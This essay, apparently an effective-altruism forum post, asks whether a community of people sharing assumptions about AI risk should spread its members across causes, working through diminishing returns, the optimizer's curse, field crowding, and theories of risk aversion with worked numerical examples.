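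Everyone's errors may also lean in the same direction. *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* suggests that effective altruists may endorse work on existential risk too readily because it is cool and high status among them. It adds that people misjudge long chains of events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. Very small probabilities are the hardest to trust. The commenter reads a figure like 0.0001% for a one-off event as roughly "I don't really know", and the probability that would justify the $3 million donation to AI, one in 8 million, is even smaller.

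The risk-neutral reply is that a correct calculation already includes the chance of error. Someone who suspects that her 0.5 probability for the shared premise is too high should lower it, then choose the career with the highest expected value. With payoffs of 10 and 3, she would stay in AI at a probability of 0.4 and leave at 0.25. Hedging would be a poor substitute for this correction, because the 600/400 split keeps 600 people in AI even if the right figure is 0.25, and keeps 400 out even if it is 0.4.

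The reply is sound, but it doesn't give the corrected figure. A discount of 40% would lower 0.5 to the break-even point of 0.3. People who got their 0.5 from the same few organisations and friends have little independent evidence about whether the right discount is 10% or 60%.

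## The case for spreading people across causes without being risk-averse

A risk-neutral community can have good reason to spread its people across causes even if it trusts its estimates completely. The fifth person to work on a problem usually finds something more useful to do than the five-thousandth, so at some point the next person should work on a different one.

Someone who maximises expected value on her own would reach the same conclusion if she knew where everyone else was going, but usually she doesn't. A thousand people who read the same career advice in the same year can each decide, correctly, that AI needs one more person, and together add more people than it needs.

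### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd has argued that people who share aims should plan as a group. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (first published in 2018) contrasts this with "single-player" thinking, in which someone picks her best option on the assumption that nobody else will react. That assumption is often fair for strangers, but it works badly among people with the same aims, because if she takes a job at a charity, the person who would otherwise have got it will do something else useful. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, described this as a chain of replacements, which ends when somebody fills a job that would have stayed empty or takes the best opportunity everyone else had passed over. So even a completely replaceable person adds somebody to the end of the chain, and she may also improve the match between people and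 jobs along the way.

The portfolio approach, a name that comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, has three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community, meaning everything above a common bar.
2. Work out which allocation of people across those opportunities would do the most good.
3. Ask what one person can do to move the community towards that allocation over the next few years.

Nobody can do the second step precisely, but 80,000 Hours offers a rough guess at the result, on the assumption that everyone agrees about priorities:

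- 40% of people in the most effective area
- 23% in the next one or two
- 12% in global priorities research, which compares causes with one another
- 15% across neglected areas that might turn out to be the best
- 10% in areas with a high probability of success

Each figure could easily be off by ten points or more, and the guess assumes that every area can absorb people equally well. It puts well under half the community in the top cause, even though it also assumes that everyone agrees on which cause that is. Disagreement about priorities would spread people further.

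80,000 Hours itself went much further towards a single cause in 2025, when it stopped most of its research on careers unrelated to AI. This can be consistent with the article's allocation, because the percentages describe a whole community, in which one organisation can specialise while others cover the rest. The article also recommends concentrating on the top areas until they fill up, which it says had probably not happened yet. But the allocation sets aside 27% of people for comparing causes and trying neglected ones. 80,000 Hours used to do some of that work, so its move makes sense as part of a portfolio only if somebody else has taken it over.

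Differences between people are also a reason to spread them across causes, even if returns never diminish. Gregory Lewis, a doctor, researched how many lives doctors save for 80,000 Hours and concluded that he could do more good outside the clinic. According to Todd, Lewis thought AI risk might be the higher priority overall, but he took a master's degree in public health because few people in the community understood pandemics. He was better placed than most of the community to fill that gap. A software engineer with no medical training could share his views on both causes and still choose to work on AI.

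### What diminishing returns do to the 1,000 people

In the earlier example, each person would do 5 expected units of good by working on AI or 3 by doing other work, so if returns are constant, all 1,000 people should work on AI.

Now suppose that the good a group does grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many people do only twice as much. With x people on AI, the expected total is

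5√x + 3√(1,000 − x)

This is highest when moving one more person in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when

5/(2√x) = 3/(2√(1,000 − x))

Rearranging gives x/(1,000 − x) = (5/3)² = 25/9, so about 735 people should work on AI and 265 on other things. If returns are instead logarithmic, so that each doubling of a group adds the same amount of good, the condition becomes 5/x = 3/(1,000 − x), and the best split is 625 and 375.

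The result depends heavily on how sharply returns fall:

| How the good done grows with people | Effect of doubling a group | On AI | On other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Good done × 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| People to the power 0.9 | × 1.87 | 994 | 6 |
| People to the power 0.8 | × 1.74 | 928 | 72 |
| Square root | × 1.41 | 735 | 265 |
| Logarithm | Adds a fixed amount | 625 | 375 |

Diminishing returns, which almost everyone accepts, are therefore not enough to justify spreading people widely across causes. If doubling the field still produces 1.87 times as much good, then under the portfolio view only six out of 1,000 people would work on other causes.

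The exact split matters less if returns fall quickly. With square-root returns, putting 600 people on AI achieves 99% of the best possible total, putting 900 there achieves 98%, and putting everyone there achieves 86%. The 600/400 split therefore loses about 1% of the expected good, compared with 16% when returns were constant.

Correlation doesn't affect this calculation, which uses only the expected 5 units, and those are the same whether or not the careers share a premise. People are spread across causes because of diminishing returns. If the premise turns out to be false, the community still has 265 people doing something useful, but that protection is a side effect. If a community's returns on AI fell very slowly, the portfolio approach would give it no such protection, however shaky its premise was.

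Correlation does matter to a risk-neutral person if a second success adds less than the first. Suppose two teams are working on the same problem, each with a 50% chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If both rely on the same theory and so succeed or fail together, that falls to 50%. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made a similar point in response to *Uncorrelated Bets*. Each additional degree of warming does more damage than the last, so the Founders Pledge climate team looks for projects that become more important when others fail, such as removing carbon from the air in case emissions don't fall fast enough. The same reasoning would favour AI safety teams that start from different theories. It isn't a reason to leave AI for global health, where a success is worth about as much whether or not the AI work succeeds.

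### Information that everyone can use

A person who tries out an unfamiliar cause learns something that others can act on. Suppose one person's work on AI is worth 5 units a year, and someone takes a year off from it to investigate a cause with a 1 in 20 chance of being worth 7. If she is the only person who would switch, she gives up 5 units for an expected gain of 0.1 units a year, and she would need 50 years to make up the loss. If 100 people would switch on her findings, the expected gain is 10 units in the first year.

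80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* made this argument in 2016, and advised people to take some jobs partly to find out what they were like and tell others. Much of its career advice at the time came from conversations with people who had spent a couple of years in a job. The later article on the portfolio approach guessed that a community should spend 5 to 30% of its resources on gaining information, through research or by testing new approaches. For 3,000 dedicated members that means 150 to 900 people, and the article guessed that the actual number was lower. It also cautioned that few people may be good at this kind of work, and that the findings are worth less if the community doesn't act on them.

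The most valuable thing to find out is probably whether the shared premise about AI is true. In the version of the example with constant returns, a community that knew the answer in advance would do 10,000 units of good if the premise was true and 3,000 if it was false. That averages 6,500, compared with 5,000 if everyone worked on AI without knowing. The community could assign up to about 230 people to the question and still do more good on average than by putting everyone on AI, if they settled it in time for the other 770 to act.

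They can't settle it that neatly, so 230 is a ceiling. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so the field gets little feedback on which strategies work. They also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". People who share most of their assumptions are badly placed to test them, and adding more people with the same assumptions won't help much.

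This argument favours causes the community knows little about, so it doesn't support sending more people to distribute malaria nets, whose effects are already well understood.

A second cause may also need some support now to survive. One reader of *Uncorrelated Bets* pointed out that a charity that looks slightly worse today may close without funding, and then won't be there if new evidence makes it look better. Ignoring it also discourages founders from starting anything similar. A risk-neutral community could therefore rationally keep a few people in its second-best cause in case it needs their skills later.

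### People and reputation

80,000 Hours describes a community's capacity to do good in the future as the sum of its members' career capital (their skills, contacts, credentials and reputations) multiplied by their ability to coordinate. Reputation affects coordination because outsiders work more readily with people they trust. According to the article, outsiders can see success most easily in global health and factory farming. So someone who helps prevent deaths from malaria may also make it slightly easier for another member to get outsiders to listen about AI.

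Compromise can have a similar effect. Suppose a member values one option at 11 units and another at 10, while the rest of the community values them at 10 and 30. The article recommends the second option. The others may have noticed something she missed, and even if they haven't, she gives up very little and earns goodwill. On these grounds, a committed AI researcher could take an unusually good opportunity in global health.

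*Uncorrelated Bets* goes further and treats compounding as a reason in itself to diversify, but compounding alone wouldn't persuade a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the community's expected size. Suppose that over a decade, putting everyone on AI will either triple the community or shrink it to a fifth of its size, while spreading people out will multiply it by 1.8 or 0.8, with even odds in both cases. After one good decade and one bad one, the concentrated community is at 60% of its original size and the diversified one is at 144%. But the expected size after two independent decades is 2.56 times the original if everyone works on AI, and only 1.69 times if they spread out.

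She would spread people across causes if growth mattered less to her as the community got larger. If each doubling is equally valuable, for example, the diversified community is clearly better. So the argument from compounding also depends on diminishing returns, this time in the size of the future community. These seem plausible, since a movement of 100,000 probably can't find ten times as many excellent projects as a movement of 10,000.

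### The optimizer's curse

So far we have taken the 5 and the 3 as given, but the highest of several estimates is probably too high, as in the earlier example of ten equal causes. This problem, called the optimizer's curse, also arises when one cause really is better than the others.

Suppose that one cause is worth 6 units and another 5, and that each estimate is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with even chances. There are four equally likely cases:

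| Estimate for the cause worth 6 | Estimate for the cause worth 5 | Higher estimate | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who always picks the cause with the higher estimate expects 6.75 units on average and gets 5.75. Each estimate was unbiased before she chose, but she is more likely to choose a cause when its estimate is too high. This gap usually grows when there are more causes to choose from.

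In the example, picking the cause with the higher estimate every time gives 5.75 units, while splitting effort evenly gives 5.5. The cause that looks best is therefore still the best bet, even though it is overrated. Some effective altruists think a community should diversify because the apparent winner may just be the cause with the largest error, but that conclusion doesn't follow directly.

The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards what is typical for causes in general. If m is the typical value, the corrected estimate is

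m + k(estimate − m)

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error (assuming that both are normally distributed). If all the estimates are equally reliable, k is the same for all of them and their order doesn't change.

The ranking of causes can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose causes are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 9 for AI, with a standard error of 4, shrinks to 5.8. An estimate of 7 for a health programme, with a standard error of 1, shrinks only to 6.6, so the health programme now ranks first. This case is plausible, because estimates for AI are probably much less reliable than estimates for malaria nets. But a risk-neutral person facing constant returns would then move everyone to the health programme, which is just as concentrated.

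Shrinking matters more to the portfolio view because it narrows the gaps between causes. The 5 and the 3 were close together, but 80,000 Hours' old ratings put AI at least 100 times ahead of factory farming. At 100 to 1, even with logarithmic returns, 990 of the 1,000 people would go to AI, so diminishing returns would do little to spread people across causes.

Now suppose the true values of causes typically differ from the middle by a factor of about three, while estimates are off by a factor of ten. Factory farming is in the middle, and AI looks 100 times better. Applying the same formula to powers of ten gives k = 0.2, so the hundredfold advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.5. With logarithmic returns, about 715 people would then go to AI and 285 to factory farming.

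The optimizer's curse therefore can't by itself justify spreading people across causes, but correcting for it can shrink AI's apparent lead enough for diminishing returns to do so. The more causes really differ in value, the less the lead shrinks. If some are thousands of times better than others, as many effective altruists believe, much more of the lead remains.

Errors may also stop being accidental. When a community is known to back whichever cause has the highest estimate, anyone who wants its money or recruits has a reason to present a generous one, though they may not mean to deceive anyone. If the community supports several good causes, they have less reason to exaggerate, but it is hard to say how much spreading this would justify.

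### How crowded AI safety has become

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly returns fall in AI safety. There is some evidence on how fast the field has grown.

In 2025, organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. If output grows with the square root of the number of people, this growth reduced the value of one more person by 40%. Someone who thought in 2022 that another person would do 5 units of good on AI safety and 3 elsewhere should then have been almost indifferent between the two by 2025. With logarithmic returns, the 5 would have fallen to 1.8, and she should have left AI safety. If output grows with the number of people to the power 0.9, the 5 would have fallen only to 4.5.

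This calculation holds everything constant except the number of workers. But AI systems also became far more capable, which gave researchers more to study and made the problem look more urgent to many people. An additional worker is less valuable when there are already more workers, but more valuable when there is more useful work to do. Headcount alone isn't enough to tell which effect was larger.

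The headcount is also rough. One research group counted as having 10 technical staff puts the number nearer 18, while perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people counted at a university centre work on risks from advanced AI. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks trying to map the field for the research fellowship MATS, explains why a better count is hard to produce. Some people help lead several organisations, and some organisations work only partly on AI. Non-Trivial, for example, supports young researchers in many causes and puts an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk. The contractor also collected annual spending figures, but there doesn't seem to be a published total.

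There is no good figure for the field's budget. Philanthropic grantmakers give AI safety hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only about 30 to 60 people worldwide work on choosing the grants. Some grantmakers say that good opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. More money is likely to come from people who have grown rich at AI companies. Another capable grantmaker could therefore be very valuable, even if another donor would not be.

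### Companies and governments

People outside the movement also count towards crowding. In the square-root example, if 1,000 outsiders already work on AI, the best split of all 2,000 people is about 1,470 on AI and 530 on other work, so the community should send only about 470 of its own 1,000 members to AI. If the outsiders all do other work, the community should send all its members to AI. The early years of AI safety resembled this second case, though the situation now may be closer to the first.

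How close depends on which people you count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 column by Parmy Olson, reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, produced the estimate by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called it too low but wouldn't give their own figures. The count of 1,100 for the whole field includes only about 100 people at those three companies. Glass.ai used a much wider definition that included security staff and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Many of them do valuable work that has little to do with a global catastrophe, and they wouldn't be a substitute for someone studying how to control a much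 more capable system.

Governments have entered the field too. The 1,100 include about 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. In the United States, a draft bill of June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. The bill's prospects were poor, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, because House Democrats intended to oppose it and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

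New institutions don't always make outsiders less useful. The same draft would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire independent auditors to judge whether a company was doing enough about catastrophic risk. A law like this could make an experienced safety researcher more valuable by creating demand for auditors, even as it brought more people and money into the field.

### What one more applicant adds

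Training programmes are very crowded. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship (MATS, 2026). A typical cohort has about 120 fellows (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), so there were roughly 18 applicants for each place. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three and added a biosecurity track. Fellowships across the field expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice as many as AI safety organisations employed in 2025.

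Eighteen applicants per place means that a typical applicant will probably be rejected, but it is weak evidence that the field is full. The ratio is a poorer guide to the value of the person who gets in, because a programme may be selective because the best candidates do far more than the rest. Many applicants may also have little chance of doing the job well, and some apply to several programmes, so there are fewer serious candidates than applications. Applying also doesn't commit anyone to the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety, but that figure covers only the people MATS accepted.

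The main shortage is of people who can supervise others. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to mentor junior ones, so they hired only juniors who needed little help and turned away other promising candidates. AI was making this worse by raising the standard a human researcher had to meet to be useful.

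A single curve for the returns to adding people hides differences between roles. Another graduate may add very little if nobody has time to supervise her, while an experienced research manager may make several graduates useful. Returns could therefore be falling steeply for graduates while still rising for research managers. Portfolio reasoning would then support directing many students to other causes and moving some senior people from those causes to AI.

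MATS could learn more than anyone else has about how much an additional place adds to the field. In summer 2026 it reviewed all its applicants centrally for the first time, so it should be able to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If most of those who missed end up in AI safety anyway, an additional place adds less than it seems to. If they go into unrelated work and the fellows do well, the field probably still has room for more people like them, provided someone can supervise them.

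## The case for accepting less expected good in return for more certainty

Someone can agree that AI work has the highest expected value, and that the thousandth person adds as much as the first, and still not want the whole community to work on AI. She would give up some expected good to avoid the even chance that all 1,000 careers achieve nothing.

Someone can accept less expected good in return for more certainty after careful thought, and not just out of timidity. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems quite rational. A commenter under *Diversify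 Your Moral Risk Portfolio* would similarly prefer a world with 500,000 happy beings for certain to an even chance of one with a million or none.

*Longtermism risk and extinction*, a forum discussion of Pettigrew's paper, considers whether Sheila's real aim is to avoid regret. If so, an ordinary expected-value calculation could count regret as a harm, and she wouldn't need a special theory of risk. This explanation works for a birthday trip but less well for altruistic decisions, because the altruist feels the regret while other people lose the expected good.

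### Two ways to be cautious

One way to be cautious is to count additional good for less when the community has already done a lot. Suppose she values a result by the square root of the total good done, so that going from 0 to 2,500 units matters as much as going from 2,500 to 10,000. With x people on AI, the community does 3,000 + 7x units of good if the shared premise is true and 3,000 − 3x if it is false. At even odds she wants to maximise

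½√(3,000 + 7x) + ½√(3,000 − 3x)

This is highest when 7/√(3,000 + 7x) = 3/√(3,000 − 3x), which gives x = 120,000/210. So about 571 people should work on AI and 429 elsewhere.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets every unit of good count equally and changes the weight of the probabilities instead. A gamble's value is its worst possible result plus each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and for a cautious person r(p) is less than p between those points. If r(p) = p², an even chance counts as only a quarter, and long shots shrink by a much larger factor. In Wilkinson's example, a roulette wheel gives a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people. This saves 1.03 lives in expectation, but with r(p) = p² it scores only 0.03.

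The table compares the two methods. The square-root column shows the guaranteed amount of good that she would value as highly as each option.

| Where the 1,000 people work | Premise true | Premise false | Expected total | Square-root value | Buchak score, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 571 on AI, 429 on other work | 6,997 | 1,287 | 4,142 | 3,571 | 2,714 |
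| All on other work | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The square-root method recommends a mixture, which gives up 17% of the expected good. Buchak's theory recommends no AI work if an even chance counts as ¼. With x people on AI, the score is then 3,000 − 3x + ¼ × 10x, or 3,000 − 0.5x, so each person on AI lowers it. With a slightly bolder attitude to risk, r(p) = p^1.5, an even chance counts as 0.354. Each person on AI then adds about half a unit, and the best choice is to put all 1,000 on AI.

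Buchak's theory can favour a mixture when both options are risky and don't always fail together. Suppose a second cause also has an even chance of yielding 10 units per person, independently of AI. Putting everyone on either cause scores 2,500, and splitting them equally scores 3,125. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide donations between charities. But that reason doesn't apply in our example, where the alternative to AI is safe.

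Both methods can also lead to choices that none of the people affected would want. A doctor with two patients can give them a drug that has a 60% chance of curing both and a 40% chance of curing neither, or she can cure one for certain and toss a coin to decide which. Each patient would prefer the drug, which gives them a 60% chance of a cure, to the coin toss, which gives them 50%. The drug scores 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 by the first method and 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 by the second. The certain cure scores 1 by both, so a doctor who used either method would toss the coin.

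### Caring about the world or about one's own difference

These calculations count only the good that the doctor or the community does. Someone could instead be cautious about how well the world goes overall. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that people often confuse these two kinds of caution, and that only caution about the difference one makes oneself supports the usual case for spreading donations. They also argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better.

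One of their examples uses a coin toss. I have set the small bonus in option B at 1 unit:

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

A gives an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20, and B gives an even chance of one worth 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But someone who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A, because B achieves nothing if the coin lands heads. With the square-root method, she would choose A unless the bonus was more than 20. B resembles AI safety work, which achieves little if the world was going to be fine anyway and a great deal if it was heading for disaster.

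In another example, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain, with a slight harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. If both gamble, exactly one of them succeeds. Each wants to be sure of saving somebody, so both choose the safe option. Together they save four lives and cause two slight harms. If both had gambled, they would have been certain to save four lives without any harm. Two AI safety teams could be in the same position if they worked from rival theories and exactly one theory was right.

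Even though most bets on AI succeed or fail together, caution about one's own impact can be self-defeating. Suppose an AI career has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good, because the premise has a 50% chance of being true and each project has a 10% chance of working if it is. With the risk weighting r(p) = p^1.5, one career scores 1.1, compared with 3 for other work, so each person in a community of 1,000 would leave AI. But if the projects succeed or fail independently when the premise is true, all 1,000 careers together score about 3,400, compared with 3,000 for other work. The same attitude to risk therefore favors staying in AI when people consider the community's total, but leaving when they consider only their own careers.

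Greaves and colleagues note that a group can avoid this kind of defeat if its members care about the difference they make together. But they ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo rather than everyone. The same question arises for effective altruists, because a patient has no reason to care whether the person who cures her belongs to the movement.

People may want their own lives to have mattered. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains a lot of caution, and they don't call it immoral. But they find it odd for someone who hoped to find meaning through benevolence to find it in choices that go against benevolence. I think this objection is right about the community's strategy but less decisive for one person choosing how to spend forty years. She can reasonably want some assurance that she won't have wasted them, provided she admits that she wants it for her own sake.

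### Adding the rest of the world's good

The square-root calculation changes if we include good that the community didn't do. Let W be a fixed amount of good that exists whatever the community chooses. The best number of people on AI is then

x = (4/21)(W + 3,000)

up to the limit of 1,000. It is 571 when W is 0 and 762 when W is 1,000, and everyone should work on AI once W reaches 2,250.

That is less than the 3,000 units the community could do by itself without working on AI. The good in the rest of the world must be vastly larger, and anything one movement does shifts the total only slightly along the curve. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so someone with a square-root utility over all the good in the world should act almost exactly as if she were risk-neutral. The commenter who preferred 500,000 happy beings for certain was choosing between entire worlds, where the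 whole curve matters, but few career decisions involve a choice like that.

In Buchak's theory, a fixed background doesn't change the ranking of options, because it adds W to every score, but an uncertain background can. Suppose a coin toss unrelated to AI decides whether the rest of the world contributes 0 or 20,000 units. Even with r(p) = p², putting everyone on AI now scores 8,750, compared with 8,000 for putting everyone on other work. The community's gamble matters less to the overall spread of outcomes when so much else is uncertain. Wilkinson suggests that other sources of uncertainty strengthen the case for risk neutrality, in addition to his argument from distant choosers.

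### When AI work is a form of insurance

How well the rest of the world does also depends on whether the premise is true. If AI is dangerous, the world is in worse shape, and this is when AI safety work does its good. Suppose that, not counting anything the community does, the world would contain 100,000 units of good if the premise is false and 50,000 if it is true.

| Where the 1,000 people work | World if premise true | World if premise false | Buchak score, r(p) = p² |
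|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 60,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| All on other work | 53,000 | 103,000 | 65,500 |

The same aversion to risk that earlier favoured putting no one into AI now favours putting everyone into it. Fire insurance works the same way. Taken alone, a policy is a gamble that usually pays nothing, but a cautious homeowner buys it because it pays when the house has burned down.

For a risk-neutral person, the break-even probability of the premise is still 0.3. Someone with r(p) = p² who wants to be sure of having made a difference needs a probability above 0.55. If she instead applies the same r to avoiding bad outcomes for the world, 0.16 is enough.

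### Pettigrew's worse outcome

The insurance argument assumes that the worst outcome is the catastrophe that AI safety work tries to prevent. Pettigrew disputes this in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* and its later, retitled version. He argues that a long and miserable future would be worse than extinction, and that preventing extinction makes both that future and a happy one more likely.

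His model has four possible futures. A long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a long miserable one, which is as bad as the happy one is good, has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100, and a middling future has the remaining probability. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The expected value of that donation is around a billion years of extremely happy life.

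Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers only moderately cautious, Sheila would value an even chance of 100 species about as much as 35 for certain. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future therefore gets more weight, although it is 100 times less likely. By this measure, preventing extinction is worse than doing nothing, and hastening it is the best option.

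Pettigrew's further argument is meant to apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. In the example, a climber leading a roped party of eight must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue towards the summit and risk a fall that would badly injure everyone. Five of them would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a choice that could harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) examines this kind of deference and the claim that it makes preventing extinction less desirable.

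Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction. He is agnostic about what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject one of the ethical assumptions behind the result. The result also depends on his numbers. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, it reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed. For more cautious people, the happy future would have to be better still.

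Some AI safety work tries to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, rather than to prevent extinction. Pettigrew's miserable future might be one in which a small oligarchy enslaves everybody else, and this work would make that future less likely if it succeeded. A cautious person who accepted Pettigrew's model could therefore have good reason to change what she does within AI. She would have a reason to leave the field only if her work made survival more likely without making a terrible future less likely.

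### Rethink Priorities' estimates

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report, Laura Duffy roughly estimates how attitudes to risk change the ranking of causes. Duffy compared animal and global health charities with two hypothetical projects on existential risk, neither specifically about AI. The risky project does more good in expectation than the conservative one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

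Each score below is the risk-adjusted good or harm per $1,000 spent, expressed as a power of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. The existential-risk rows assume that the benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unknown probabilities |
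|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Duffy's model, even slight aversion to the risk of making no difference rules out the risky existential-risk project. The conservative project is still worth funding with slight aversion, but not with moderate aversion. Suppose a donor would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral donor would require a 1% chance, and one with the risk-weighting function r(p) = p² would require 10%. The donor who requires 3% shouldn't fund either project. Aversion to the worst outcomes doesn't rule out either project, and the conservative one still scores well if the donor also dislikes unknown probabilities.

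The scores also depend on what counts as making a difference. In the second column, only preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened counts. If lowering the probability of a catastrophe is valuable in itself, the conservative project scores 4 even with strong aversion to unknown probabilities, while the risky one still falls to −5. For a cautious person, choosing a project that is unlikely to backfire may matter more than leaving the field.

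Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports a similar split over insects, which are very numerous but may not be sentient. Helping them looks better under one kind of risk aversion and worse under two others.

These figures are better evidence of how much the kind of caution matters than of which charity is best. Many of the inputs are guesses, and Duffy's model covers small donations at one point in time, without diminishing returns. It also leaves out the risk of enormous suffering in the future. That omission probably explains much of the disagreement with Pettigrew, because his result depends on that risk.

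The estimates also suggest that people who leave AI risk work to be sure of making a difference shouldn't automatically go into global health. Cage-free campaigns beat the Against Malaria Foundation by at least a factor of ten under nearly every attitude to risk that Duffy tested, though this depends on how much hens can suffer compared with people.

### Choosing the best worst case

Someone who doesn't trust any probability for the premise might use a minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. If the community counts only the good it does itself, everyone should then do other work, which guarantees 3,000 units. At even odds, this gives up 2,000 expected units, or 40%. Under the same rule, everyone should still do other work if the premise were 99% likely, even though that would mean giving up an expected 9,900 units for 3,000.

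A milder version minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what the community achieved and what it could have achieved had it known the truth. With x people on AI, the regret is 7,000 − 7x if the premise is true and 3x if it is false. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 700. At even odds, this split has an expected total of 4,400, only 12% below the maximum. But the rule gives the same split whether the premise has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the split depends heavily on the assumed best case. If AI work could yield 100 units per person instead of 10, the rule would put 970 people on AI.

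The minimax rule also leads to a different choice when the community considers the whole world. In the insurance example, the worst case is 60,000 units if everyone works on AI and 53,000 if everyone does other work.

There are less drastic ways to deal with uncertain probabilities. Suppose the community thinks the probability of the premise is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected good from putting everyone on AI is then between 2,000 and 8,000 units. Greaves and colleagues describe one method, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures. The average falls below 3,000 only if the lowest figure gets more than five-sixths of the weight, a very pessimistic weighting. They add that the danger of extinction is already very uncertain, and see no particular reason to think that work to reduce it makes the world's prospects more uncertain.

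### When caution would justify leaving AI

The more likely the community thinks the premise is, the more cautious it must be to prefer leaving AI. If it counts only the good it does itself, leaving means choosing a certain 3,000 units over a gamble on 10,000. Many thoughtful people would refuse the gamble at even odds, fewer would at 70%, and hardly anyone would at 90%. With r(p) = p^k, refusing requires k above about 1.7 at even odds, 3.4 at 70% and 11 at 90%. The argument from caution is therefore most likely to persuade people who already seriously doubt the premise.

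Anyone making this case also needs a reason to care about the community's own record separately from how the rest of the world goes. I don't think benevolence provides one. The wish for a meaningful life might, but it is a better reason for someone to choose a safer career for herself than for an adviser to steer hundreds of strangers away from the work expected to help the most people.

People who care about the world as a whole can justify giving up AI work for more certainty only if they believe that the work tends to backfire, or that it preserves humanity for a future that is likely enough to be terrible. Anyone who believes either should carefully examine which AI projects it applies to before telling people to leave the field.

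## How the shared assumptions about AI could prove wrong

Someone who works on AI risk relies on several claims, not just the single true-or-false premise discussed so far. AGI has to arrive while her work still matters, but not before she is ready. It has to be hard to control, and people like her have to be able to change what happens. The danger she works on also has to be the one that matters. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Some of these errors would waste nearly all work on AI risk, while others would waste only one branch of it.

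| What happens | Which AI work suffers | When people would find out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes decades late | Nearly all of it | Gradually, with no clear date |
| AGI comes within a year or two | Long training, slow research, recruitment | Soon, but too late to change course |
| Ordinary engineering is enough to control AI | Most work on loss of control | After years of experience with very capable systems |
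| Outsiders add little | Outside work or company jobs, depending on why | Perhaps never |
| The main danger is concentrated power | Mainly technical work on control | Suddenly after a coup, slowly otherwise |

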